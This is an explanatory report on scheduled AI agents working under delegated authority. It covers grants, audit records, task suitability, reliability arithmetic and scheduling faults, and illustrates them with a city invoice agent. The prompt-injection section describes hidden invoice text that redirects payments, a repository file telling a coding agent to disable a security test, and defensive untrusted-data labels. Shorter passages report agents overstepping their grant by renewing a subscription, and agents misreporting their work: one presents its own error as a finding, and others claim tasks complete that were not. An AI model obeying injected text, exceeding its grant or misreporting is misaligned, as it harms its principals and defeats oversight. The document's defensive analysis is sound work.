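# AI agents that run on schedules under delegated authority: permissions, records and oversight in public administration and business

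## What a delegated agent is

A delegated agent is an AI agent that a person or organisation has authorised to do recurring work on their behalf. It starts on a schedule or in response to an event, with no user present. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses a step, carries it out through other software, and uses the result to choose the next step. Companies use delegated agents to compile weekly reports, review new computer code, sort customer feedback and reconcile accounts.

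One example is an agent in a city accounts office. At 06:00 every weekday except public holidays, before any staff arrive, it collects suppliers' invoices, matches each one to its purchase order, and prepares the payments. It handles 40 invoices a run and makes 250 runs a year, for a total of 10,000 invoices. A member of staff, not the agent, releases the payments later in the morning.

The fictional office does ordinary work. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an agent that the company's accounting team built for the month-end close, the routine in which accountants settle a month's books. The agent prepares journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations within minutes, along with workpapers containing the inputs and control totals a reviewer needs.

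### Three properties

A delegated agent runs without a live user, acts under a stated grant, and leaves records of what it did.

A run is one execution of the agent, from start to result, and a trigger is whatever starts a run. A trigger can be a time, a message from another program, or an event such as a new file. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists events that include a new Gmail message from a particular sender and a new message in a Slack channel.

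The user's absence matters mainly because of consent. Anthropic lets people save a prompt (a set of written instructions) that its programming agent, Claude Code, carries out on a schedule. According to the company's documentation, the saved prompt cannot count as approval for anything that comes up during the run. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a particular action or to a wider grant of permission. So the accounts manager who wrote the invoice agent's instructions in March has not approved an unusual step the agent proposes in November. A run may still pause and wait for somebody to answer a question, but it can start, and usually finish, with nobody watching.

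The grant is the authority that the agent has for its task, including its limits and how long it lasts. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, which in the example is the city. "Match each day's invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments for those that agree, until 31 December" would be a usable grant. Under it, the agent has no authority to sign contracts or change a supplier's bank details, even if doing so seems helpful. The principal can withdraw a grant before it expires, which is called revocation. The term also covers withdrawing the keys that go with the grant.

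*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The paper normally reserves the word for tasks too complex for a simple subroutine. The transfer of accountability fits software poorly, because a city can't discipline its invoice agent or take it to court. OpenAI's guide for corporate security officers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. For delegated agents, it is clearer to say that the principal transfers some authority to the agent but remains accountable.

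If the principal has to answer for 10,000 invoices a year that nobody watched the agent handle, somebody must be able to reconstruct from the records what happened to any one of them. An audit record is a stored account of who authorised an action, which agent did it, with what inputs and with what result. A log line such as "payment created, 06:04" is not enough, because it leaves open what OpenAI calls a basic executive question: "under whose authority did the agent perform this work?" An independent record is an account of the same action made by a party other than the agent, its harness (the software around the model) or whoever operates it. The difference becomes important as soon as anyone doubts the operator.

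### Chatbots, scripts and employees

A delegated agent can act before anyone reads its output, and people may read about what it did only afterwards, or not at all. A chatbot replies when someone writes to it, and that person reads the reply, perhaps carelessly, before anything happens as a result.

A delegated agent works out its steps as it runs, so it can handle an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, but nobody can list in advance everything it might do. By contrast, a scheduled script repeats a list of commands at a fixed time, and robotic process automation replays the clicks and keystrokes a clerk would make in office programs. Both follow steps that a developer set beforehand, and both tend to stop when the input doesn't fit.

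Sellers like to compare delegated agents to employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers that they could delegate work to the company's new agents as they would to an engineer or a chief of staff, CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. But employing people creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which the person who does the work has private interests and may pursue them at the expense of whoever assigned it. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though a badly specified objective can still lead an agent away from what its principal wanted. A more practical difference is that a competent employee usually knows which decisions belong to somebody else, while an agent may not.

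OpenAI illustrates this with three versions of an invoice workflow. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to go ahead or ask. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules consistently and at any scale, but stops when a case falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use, and adapts when information is missing. All three reach the same result on a routine, approved invoice.

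Then the agent discovers that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent tries to renew it. The organisation permits both the supplier and the amount, and the agent has access to the payment system and stays below its transaction limit. The payment passes each of these checks, but nobody has authorised the organisation to enter into a new contract, which is what a renewal amounts to. In OpenAI's example, the employee recognises a new commitment and refers it upwards, while the conventional software stops because no rule covers the case. The agent "may infer that renewal supports the task" and attempt to pay.

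The example makes the employee and the software look a little more reliable than they are. Real employees renew things they shouldn't, and a carelessly written payment script would pay a renewal notice that looked like an invoice. Still, a good employee avoids the mistake by understanding the job, and the software avoids it because it can do nothing except the job. An agent has more freedom than the software and a less dependable sense of the job than a good employee, so it needs some other limit. Adding "do not renew subscriptions" to the instructions would deal with this case but not others like it. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment, so that routine invoices go through and the renewal goes to a person.

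### The parts

The model reads and decides, but it produces only text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, meaning a function such as "look up purchase order 4471" or "create a draft payment". The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. OpenAI describes the harness as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and a place to run. It also warns that a harness doesn't by itself isolate the agent from other systems. Isolation depends on the computer the harness runs on and the controls around it.

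Some tools work on the agent's own computer. Others reach an outside service, such as email or a payment system, through a connector. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that services use to offer their functions to agents. Before granting access, the service checks the agent's credential, a token or key that shows the agent is authorized.

A credential often allows more than the grant does. A credential for the accounts mailbox may give access to ten years of correspondence when the task needs only this morning's invoices. OpenAI writes, "A runtime credential is not task authority". Because credentials don't reliably limit an agent to its task, organisations add policy checks, which are rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model before an action takes effect. "Refuse any payment larger than its purchase order" is a policy check if a program in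 the finance system applies it, but only advice to the model if it appears in the agent's instructions.

### One run of the invoice agent

At 06:00 a scheduler, a program that starts tasks at set times, sets off the trigger and the harness starts a new run. The harness gives the model its saved instructions and a list of tools: one to read the accounts mailbox, one to look up purchase orders and delivery notes, and one to create draft payments. Each tool reaches a service through a connector, and the service checks a credential before it responds.

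The agent then goes through the 40 invoices. For most of them, the supplier, quantity and price agree with the purchase order, and the agent creates a draft payment. A road salt supplier has billed for the 60 tonnes the city ordered, but the delivery note lists 52. In a covering email, the supplier promises the rest on Thursday. A script that compared the three figures would reject the invoice without explanation. The agent can read the email, set the invoice aside and leave a note for the clerk about the missing eight tonnes.

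Each draft payment must pass a policy check, in which a short program in the city's finance system compares the amount with the purchase order and the bank account with the city's list of suppliers. If either doesn't match, the program blocks the draft, regardless of any reasons in the model's output. Drafts that pass go to the payment service at the city's bank, where the agent's credential lets it create payments but not release them.

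After the last invoice, the harness writes the audit record, which lists the grant and who issued it, the agent's identity, the invoices the agent read, the drafts it created and the invoices it set aside. The bank keeps its own log of the drafts it received, which is an independent record because neither the agent nor the city wrote it. No money has moved when the run ends. Later in the morning a payments officer goes through the drafts and releases them, and this release is the approval.

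### Prompt injection

During the run the agent reads invoices, emails and delivery notes that the city didn't write. These are untrusted content, meaning text that the agent needs for its work but that has no authority to instruct it. A clerk who finds the words "ignore your manager and pay this twice" in an invoice easily recognizes that they aren't an instruction from the manager. This is harder for a language model because it receives both the principal's instructions and the supplier's paperwork as text, and has to work out from context which is which.

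Prompt injection exploits this. Somebody hides instructions in untrusted content, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. A fraudster might send the city an invoice with a line in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, that payment should go to the account below, and that the accounts office has already agreed. The fraudster doesn't need to break into anything or steal a password, because anyone can send the city an invoice. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a file in a code repository contains an instruction for a coding agent to switch off a security test while it is fixing something unrelated. The subscription renewal is a different problem because it involves no attacker.

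Developers try to help the model tell instructions from data. When another program starts a scheduled task in Claude Code and sends text with it, Anthropic wraps that text in a label that marks it as untrusted data and tells Claude not to follow any instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. The label is useful, but it is also text that the model has to interpret. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense", which is a major reason to use policy checks, since they work the same way whatever the model has read.

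### What is on offer in late 2026

Claude Code's scheduled tasks, formerly called routines, run on Anthropic's cloud machines, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed. Anthropic still labels them a research preview. OpenAI sells two products of this kind. The first is workspace agents, which a team builds once and shares. OpenAI released them as a preview on 22 April 2026 and made them generally available to business and education customers on 22 May, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. The second is Dots, "always-on agents" with a cloud computer each, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Dots reached subscribers on the $20-a-month plan on 2 December, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse*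 (2026) promises that Muse will keep working after people close the app and will check with them before it sends an email or buys anything. Other agents are open source, so anyone can inspect and run their code. The best known is probably OpenClaw, on which Meta modelled Muse, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*.

These products fit the definition to different degrees. A scheduled task with a saved prompt comes close to the invoice agent, because somebody has written down a job and one can ask whether a given action belongs to it. Dots and Muse take goals as well as jobs, and Muse also makes suggestions unprompted. A goal such as "lower my bills" makes the limits of the grant much less clear, so they depend more on the user's settings for which apps the agent may use and when it must ask. Meta says that Muse shows people a complete audit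 trail of what it has done and plans to do, but this audit record is not independent, because Meta operates both the agent and the trail.

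## Which tasks suit a delegated agent

Whether a task suits a delegated agent depends largely on six properties. The task repeats, people can check the result easily, they can undo mistakes, the agent needs only narrow authority, it reads little untrusted content, and it can recognise unusual cases and pass them to a person. Matching invoices has most of these properties, but it exposes the agent to untrusted content because every invoice comes from an outsider.

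Some tasks that have all six still don't need an agent. The World Economic Forum, in *AI Agents in Action* (2026), suggests asking whether one can define success without specifying every step. If a programmer can list the steps, an ordinary script is the better choice. A script can compare an invoice total with a purchase order, but finding that total in invoices with dozens of layouts may require an agent.

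### The six properties

Repetition makes the set-up worthwhile. Writing the instructions, creating the credential, setting the limits and testing the agent takes about as much work for a job that comes up twice a year as for one that comes up 250 times. Repetition also produces evidence of how well the agent performs. After a month the accounts office has about 800 matched invoices to compare with what its clerks would have done. Preparing the annual budget yields one result a year, and by the next budget the office will probably be using a different model.

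Some work takes much less effort to check than to do. A clerk can compare an invoice with its purchase order in seconds, whereas checking a market analysis properly may take as long as writing it. The Center for AI Safety tried having an AI check work on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the AI judge ranked the models in the right order but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was faulty, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting it. Invoices are easier to check because the right answer is usually a number that the city already holds.

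Reversibility matters because most human checks of a delegated agent come after it has acted. A clerk can delete a draft payment, but once the payment goes out, the city has to ask for its money back. The Forum advises organisations to start with workflows in which errors do little harm and leave no lasting effect. An error can also become harder to undo over time. A bad draft that is harmless at 07:00 is a loss by noon if the payments officer has released it.

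Narrow authority limits the damage from unforeseen mistakes. The invoice agent reads one mailbox, looks up orders and creates drafts. An agent told to "keep our suppliers happy" might need to pay early, agree prices and write to anyone. A rough test is whether the principal can write the grant in a sentence or two without using vague words like "appropriate".

Outsiders can influence an agent through the untrusted content it reads. The risk depends mostly on who can write that content, and less on how much of it there is. An agent that answers the public mailbox reads almost entirely text from strangers, while one that summarises the city's own meter readings reads almost none. The invoice agent is closer to the mailbox agent, which is why the city has a policy check on bank accounts.

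The ability to pass on unusual cases is the hardest of the six to judge in advance, because the agent first has to notice that something is wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked models to do the work of their own research group, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their limit on text too low, so 22% of the runs could return no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An agent that mistakes its own error for a result won't pass it on as an unusual case. Tasks are safer when exceptions can be found with a simple rule, such as checking for a total that doesn't match or a supplier who isn't on the list.

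### How the properties combine

The six features interact, so counting how many a task has would be misleading. Untrusted content is a much bigger problem for an agent that can move money than for one that can only write drafts. An easy check helps little if the harm is already permanent by the time someone makes it. The table compares two tasks from business with two from public administration.

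| | Weekly stock report with explanations (business) | Rejecting weak job applicants (business) | Asking for missing permit documents (public) | Allocating emergency housing (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Every Monday | Every night | Every night | Daily, but no two cases are alike |
| Cheap to check | Yes, against the stock database | No, nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done | Yes, by looking at the file | No, experienced caseworkers disagree |
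| Mistakes can be undone | Yes, with a corrected report | Rarely, once the applicant has taken another job | Yes, with an apology | Not for nights already spent without shelter |
| Authority | Read one database, write one file | Turn people down on the firm's behalf | Send one standard letter | Grant or refuse a public service |
| Untrusted content | Almost none | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Much of it |
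| Exceptions are easy to spot | Mostly | No, an unusual career can look like a weak one | Yes, the document is there or it isn't | No, exceptions are the job |

Rejecting job applicants is poorly suited to an agent, even though the task recurs every night and involves a lot of dull reading. If the agent turns away a good candidate, the firm never finds out, so it can run the agent for years without learning that anything is wrong. The permit agent also reads documents from strangers, but if it can open only the application it is working on, the worst that a hidden instruction could cause is a mistaken letter.

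A task that doesn't suit an agent often includes steps an agent could handle. A housing office shouldn't let an agent decide who gets a flat, but it could have one collect each family's documents before a caseworker opens the file.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If each run of the invoice agent has a 99% chance of success, it will fail 2.5 times on average in a year of 250 runs. The chance of a year with no failures is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. For an even chance of a year without failures, the success rate would have to be about 99.7%, or one failure in roughly 360 runs.

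The same thing happens inside a run. If the agent handles each invoice correctly 99.5% of the time, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. So at least one invoice is wrong on nearly one morning in five, and about 50 of the 10,000 invoices are wrong over the year. The agent's accuracy can correctly be reported as 99.5% per invoice or about 82% per run.

According to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has reported similar accuracy figures for its benefit claims, with 94% of individual issues correct but only 83% of whole claims. A claim can cover several medical conditions, and one wrong decision makes the whole claim inaccurate. If every claim had exactly three issues and the errors were independent, 94% accuracy per issue would give 0.94³, or 83%, per claim. Real claims vary in length, so the close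 match is partly coincidence. The department speeds up this work with software called Automated Decision Support, which isn't an AI agent, but the same arithmetic applies to software, agents and clerks.

A short pilot can reveal a good deal about how accurately the agent processes invoices, but very little about rare failures of the whole run, such as a morning when the agent skips half the mailbox and doesn't report the omission. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs succeed, the city would need about 300 runs in a row without a failure, which is more than a year of weekday mornings. To be equally confident that the agent processes at least 99.5% of invoices correctly, the city would need about 600 invoices in a row without an error, which take the agent three weeks.

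Passing doubtful cases to a clerk improves these numbers a lot. If the agent sets aside 300 invoices a year, a little over one a day, and these include 40 of the 50 it would have got wrong, it handles the other 9,700 with 10 errors. The share of entirely correct runs then rises from 82% to about 96%. The clerk also has to check 260 invoices that the agent would have handled correctly. If the agent picked its 300 at random, they would include only one or two of the errors, so the gain depends on how well it identifies the invoices it would get wrong.

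### When errors come together

These calculations assume that errors are independent, so a failure on Tuesday does not make one on Wednesday more likely. Errors are often correlated, however, which leaves their average number unchanged but spreads them very differently over the year.

The same 1% failure rate could come entirely from episodes. If the layout of the order system changes, for example, the agent might fail every morning for two working weeks until somebody notices. One such episode every four years gives the same average of 2.5 failures a year, but raises the chance of a year without failures from 8% to about 78%. The agent can then look excellent for a long time before failing ten times in a row, so a manager can conclude less from two clean years than it seems.

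Errors can cost more when they are correlated. One supplier might send 50 invoices a year, each with an early-payment discount that the agent always misses. The agent is still 99.5% accurate, but every error favours the same company, which has no reason to complain. However, a clerk who finds one of these errors can quickly find the other 49, while unrelated errors have to be found one by one.

The Forum warns that one flaw in a model can simultaneously affect every agent an organisation has built on it. This weakens the popular safeguard of having a second agent check the first. If each agent missed 0.5% of errors independently of the other, both would go wrong on about one invoice in 40,000, or one every four years. But if both misread the same unusual layout, the second check adds almost nothing. Ordinary software that compares the amounts is a better second check because it goes wrong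 in different ways.

### What current agents achieve

An organisation that delegates a daily job to an agent needs to know whether the model will complete the same kind of task again tomorrow, but most published benchmarks report how often a model completes a task. AA-AnalystAgent, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to measuring this consistency. Models answer questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts, according to OpenAI figures in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

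Two very different agents could each answer 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that figure would imply about 91% accuracy on any single attempt, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. Another agent might always get 62.5% of the questions right and always get the rest wrong. The second agent has the lower average accuracy but is much better suited to scheduled work, because an organisation can find out which questions it always gets right and give it only those. Five attempts are still a short trial, because a model that answers a question correctly nine times in ten will get it right on all five attempts 59% of the time.

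Whole business workflows are harder. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the AutomationBench benchmark with 53.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the share of real research tasks at the company that its coding agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. Between August and October they succeeded at 69% of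 communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

Monitoring resembles a delegated agent's work more than anything else on that list, since the agent watches something, compares it with what should happen, and reports. But a good score at monitoring can still be too low to depend on. An agent that succeeded 79% of the time would fail on more than 50 of 250 mornings. Launching a run is also repetitive, yet agents do much worse at it, so repetition alone doesn't make a task suitable.

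These numbers could be misleading in either direction. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as the news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Research tasks also vary far more than invoices do, and an accounts office can spend months adjusting one agent to one job. However, TechRadar notes that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. This is an annoyance when a user is working with the agent, but in a scheduled run the mistakes may go straight into the accounts.

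In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' data to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. These take a human about nine minutes in Google's data and 16 in OpenAI's, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The exact numbers depend on those adjustments. Still, an 80% success rate would mean 50 failed mornings a year for the invoice agent. A long invoice run is tolerable only because it consists of 40 short tasks that the city can check one by one.

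Epoch AI sets a stricter standard, with graders marking each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to an employee. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces if a person had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that involves judgement, such as designing a chart in the house style.

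In November, Hong (2026) graded Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general benchmarks. An organisation choosing a model for a recurring job would learn more from testing candidates on 50 of its own past cases than from the index.

Epoch has nevertheless automated part of one job. It dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now uses AI for some of that work every day. The task is small and repetitive, and anyone can quickly see whether a chart is right.

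### Seventy government functions

The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) sorts public work in this way. The Forum produced it with Capgemini, a consulting firm that sells technology projects to governments. The report divides government into 70 functions, which are recurring activities such as "document validation and processing" that many departments share. Experts in agentic AI and public-sector operations scored each function, and practitioners and public-sector specialists reviewed the scores. The scores are expert judgements about typical conditions around the world, not results from testing agents on the functions.

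The team scored each function's readiness on nine criteria. Three concern potential: whether the function can be automated or needs human judgement, whether it needs an agent or only simpler software, and whether its volume or importance justifies the investment. The other six concern complexity: the quality of the data, the difficulty of connecting existing systems, resistance from staff, the risk of bias or harm, the severity and reversibility of errors, and privacy. The readiness score is potential minus complexity.

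Cybersecurity monitoring came first, followed by providing public information, monitoring the performance of computer systems, and managing appointments and queues. Payment processing and reconciliation, the function closest to the invoice agent, came 14th, and managing employees' performance came last. The order broadly agrees with OpenAI's results, with watching and reporting ranked above deciding. Tasks that sound alike can rank far apart, as calculating and distributing benefits came 12th while deciding who is eligible for them came 61st.

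The Forum's headline result, that 50% of the functions combine significant potential with manageable complexity, deserves less weight because it follows from the sorting method. The Forum ranked the 70 functions and put the top 10 in a high-readiness area, the next 25 in a medium area and the bottom 35 in a low one. The top two areas would have held half of the functions however suitable the functions were. PYMNTS, a payments industry news site, went further and reported that half of the functions "are ready for agentic AI deployment now". The Forum recommends early deployment, with safeguards, only for the top 10, and phased work after further preparation for the next 25.

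Some of the text also conflicts with the ranking. The Forum writes that two-thirds of the 15 functions in its "public services" category are in the high-readiness area, but that area holds only 10 functions, and only three of them are public services. It uses eligibility decisions as an example of the medium area, but its list puts eligibility assessment in the low one. The individual ranks are probably best read as rough guesses, and the Forum tells governments to rescore the functions for local conditions.

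A bigger problem for delegated agents is that none of the nine criteria covers how much untrusted content the agent would read or how much work it would take to check the results. And because the method subtracts one score from the other, high potential can offset serious risks, although the Forum insists that a function needs to do well on both. Reversibility is only part of one criterion, but a lack of it can be enough to rule out a task for an agent that runs unwatched.

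"Tender preparation and awarding" ranks sixth, one place above document validation, but only the preparation suits a delegated agent. An agent could do much of that work, which is mostly assembling documents that an official can read before publication. Awarding a tender commits public money based on bids from companies that want to win, and the losers may go to court. A city that relied on the ranking alone would put both tasks under one grant of authority.

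## How a scheduled run works

An organisation that delegates a task to an agent needs a way to start the agent at the right time, give it instructions, and find out how the run went. Claude Code's scheduled tasks are a good example because Anthropic documents them in detail. They are for programmers, but an invoice agent goes through much the same steps.

### From trigger to tool call

A Claude Code task can run on a schedule, at most once an hour. It can also start when another program sends a request with a secret token to the task's own web address, or when an event occurs on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. One task can combine all three triggers, so a task that reviews code might run every night, after each release, and whenever somebody proposes a change.

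The trigger normally opens a new session, which is one continuous exchange between the model and its tools. Two updates to the same proposed change open two sessions, and neither has any information about the other. Claude Code copies the task's code repositories onto a cloud machine and gives the model the saved prompt. The trigger shows only that an authorised user of the account stored this prompt earlier, so the prompt doesn't count as an approval. Since nobody is there to answer questions, the prompt has to explain the whole job and define success. With a prompt like "Match today's invoices", the agent has to guess whether amounts that differ by 60 cents count as a match.

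Claude Code labels text from another program, such as an error report, as untrusted, which limits the harm from a stolen token. A thief could start only the task the token belongs to and couldn't rewrite its instructions. The label also inconveniences honest users, because the agent treats the incoming text as background and doesn't act on it unless the saved prompt mentions it. An owner who gets round this by writing "do whatever the incoming message asks" in the prompt loses the protection.

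Many agents also load memory, which is made up of notes saved from earlier runs or conversations. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* explains that in Hermes, an agent that people can run on their own machines, each scheduled run starts without the conversation from previous runs but loads files of lasting facts and preferences. The invoice agent might have a note that one supplier always bills in two halves. A false note would also carry over into every later run.

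The agent then works through its tool calls. In Claude Code, the settings for repositories, network access and connectors determine what those calls can reach. By default, a run can contact a list of sites that software developers commonly need, and requests to other sites fail. Connectors aren't limited to this list because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so a task with a restricted network can still write to a company's chat system. A new task includes every connector on the owner's account until somebody removes the unneeded ones, so an owner who skips this step may give a code-review task access to email. Whatever the agent does through these connections appears under the owner's name.

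### A finished session and a finished task

When a run ends, Claude Code lists it as Succeeded, Failed or Cancelled. "Succeeded" means that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. If the agent couldn't finish the work, or the network blocked a request, only the transcript shows it. For example, if the invoice agent can't open the mailbox one morning, reports the problem and stops, the run is still listed as Succeeded even though no supplier gets paid. "Cancelled" can mislead too, because archiving the session of a successful run changes its status to Cancelled.

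Anthropic recommends opening the run and reading the transcript. This is good advice for a new task, but reading 250 transcripts a year would use up much of the time the agent saves.

Other schedulers narrow the gap a little. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the software doesn't count a run as successful if the system blocked one of its commands, and it asks the model once more for a result if the final reply was only something like "on it". Hermes records separately whether the agent finished and whether its message reached anyone, since a completed report may never arrive. None of these checks shows that the work is correct, and the agent's own account is weak evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the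 state of the computer showed that it had not.

A scheduler can require an agent to produce output that it can check. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an agent that writes a digest of the day's changes with nobody present. Its prompt requires it to save the digest as a file and end its last message with a line in a fixed format giving the file's name and the number of items. An ordinary program reads that line. If the line is missing or the agent reaches its step limit, the run counts as a failure, and the scheduler can try again or alert somebody. Jin and colleagues propose this design but didn't measure how many bad runs it catches.

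The fixed line proves that the agent reached the end and followed the format, but not that the number is right. The check is much stronger if the scheduler can compare the number with one from another source. The invoice agent could end each run with three counts, such as 40 invoices received, 37 drafts created and 3 set aside. A run that skipped half the mailbox might report 20, 18 and 2, which also add up. The scheduler would catch the omission only by comparing the first count with the mail server's record of how many invoices had arrived.

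The result of a run then has to reach a person. OpenClaw can send failure notices to a different place from ordinary results, which helps when the usual channel has failed. If an agent reports only problems, silence can mean either that all is well or that the run never started. A one-line message every morning removes this ambiguity, provided that another program raises an alarm if no message has arrived by 07:00.

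### Fresh sessions and shared ones

OpenClaw offers two kinds of scheduled work, which differ mainly in what the agent remembers. Its *Heartbeat* page describes a periodic check that runs every 30 minutes by default, in the same session where the user chats with the agent. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, it replies with a code that the software hides from the user. The second kind is a cron job, named after the Unix program that starts other programs at set times. A cron job can run in a fresh session.

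In a shared session, the agent can use earlier conversation during a heartbeat, such as a remark by the accounts manager yesterday that the city is in a dispute with a supplier. But the model has to process the whole conversation again at each check, up to 48 times a day. The agent can also return to old tasks, which is presumably why OpenClaw's standard heartbeat prompt includes an instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. Heartbeats also have to wait while the session is busy. Users can now choose a fresh session for heartbeats, which OpenClaw recommends as a way to cut costs.

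The invoice agent should start each run in a new conversation, so that Tuesday's run doesn't depend on what somebody typed on Monday. If a run goes wrong, the transcript, the saved prompt and any memory files together contain nearly everything the model had to work with. Facts that later runs need, such as which invoices already have a draft, are safer in a database than in a conversation.

### Who keeps the clock

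Some agents can schedule themselves by setting a timer or repeating a task in a loop. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes relying on this to keep coding agents working around the clock. Anderson, who works at IBM Research, had the agents fixing bugs in a dashboard he maintains for managing groups of computers. Requests for permission interrupted the sessions, and usage limits ended them with nothing to restart them. Some sessions filled up until the agent lost its instructions, and some loops stopped without an error message. Anderson would wake up to find that every agent had been idle for hours.

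Anderson then built Hive, which leaves the timekeeping to ordinary Linux programs. These programs start the agents, check every 20 minutes that each one is still active, and restart any that have stalled. The agents do the work they receive and then wait for more. They record their work in a shared ledger outside their sessions, so a restarted agent can find out what its predecessor was doing.

According to Anderson, the change eliminated the silent stops. The evidence is thin, since it comes from about a week of use on one project with one maintainer. The reasoning is stronger, because an agent can't detect that its own session has died. Claude Code's cloud tasks, Hermes and OpenClaw's cron jobs also keep the clock outside the model.

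Scheduling a task doesn't guarantee that it will run. OpenClaw's scheduler stops if its host program stops, and Shapira and colleagues found that its scheduled tasks frequently failed to start during their study. A later version fixed part of the problem.

### Late, missed and overlapping runs

Scheduled jobs had timing faults before AI agents existed. A Claude Code task set for exactly 09:00 can start several minutes late, so Anthropic suggests a time such as 09:07. If the owner types a custom schedule without a time zone, Claude Code treats the hours as UTC, so a job meant for 06:00 in New York runs at 01:00 in winter. In OpenClaw, a schedule meant as "09:00 on the 15th, if it is a Monday" runs on every 15th and every Monday, so a job that should run at most once a month runs five or six times.

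Scheduled runs can also be missed. Claude's desktop app can run tasks on the user's own computer, but only while the app is open and the computer is awake. According to Anthropic, when the computer wakes up, the app starts one catch-up run for the most recently missed time in the past seven days and discards the older ones. Cloud tasks avoid this problem, but if a task's connection to GitHub expires, Claude Code skips its runs and turns the task off after 72 hours. The owner then has to reconnect and turn the task back on.

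A late run is harder to predict with an agent than with a script. A script that runs at 23:00 instead of 09:00 does the same thing, whereas an agent reads its instructions again in new circumstances and may act differently. Suppose the invoice agent's computer is down from Tuesday to Thursday. On Friday, an agent told to "match today's invoices" leaves 120 invoices in the mailbox, while one told to "match every invoice that has no draft and no note" picks them all up. Anthropic suggests writing conditions into the prompt, such as skipping a code review after 17:00 and posting a summary of what the task missed. Describing the outstanding work is usually simpler than foreseeing every delay.

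Hermes keeps the most careful record of missed runs. Each planned run either happens once or Hermes logs why it didn't. A daily job that starts up to two hours after its scheduled time counts as late. After that, Hermes combines all the runs the job has missed into one catch-up run, unless the operator has turned catch-up off.

Runs can also overlap. If one is still going when the next starts, both may find the same invoice without a draft, and each may create one. Scripts usually take about the same time every day, but an agent can take far longer than usual on a puzzling invoice, so a gap between runs that was long enough in testing may later be too short. The desktop app skips a run if the previous one is still going. In Hermes, each run claims its job and renews the claim every minute, which stops a second copy from starting.

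### Paying an invoice twice

At 06:12 the invoice agent asks the bank to create a draft payment of €4,180 for invoice 2291, from a plumbing firm. After thirty seconds with no reply, the connector reports a timeout. The agent receives the same error message whether the request never reached the bank, the bank created the draft but its reply was lost, or the request is still waiting in a queue.

If the agent gives up, the plumber may go unpaid. If it tries again, it may create a second draft payment, and both drafts will pass the city's policy check because each matches the purchase order and the firm's bank account. The last chance to catch the duplicate is then a payments officer's review of 40 drafts.

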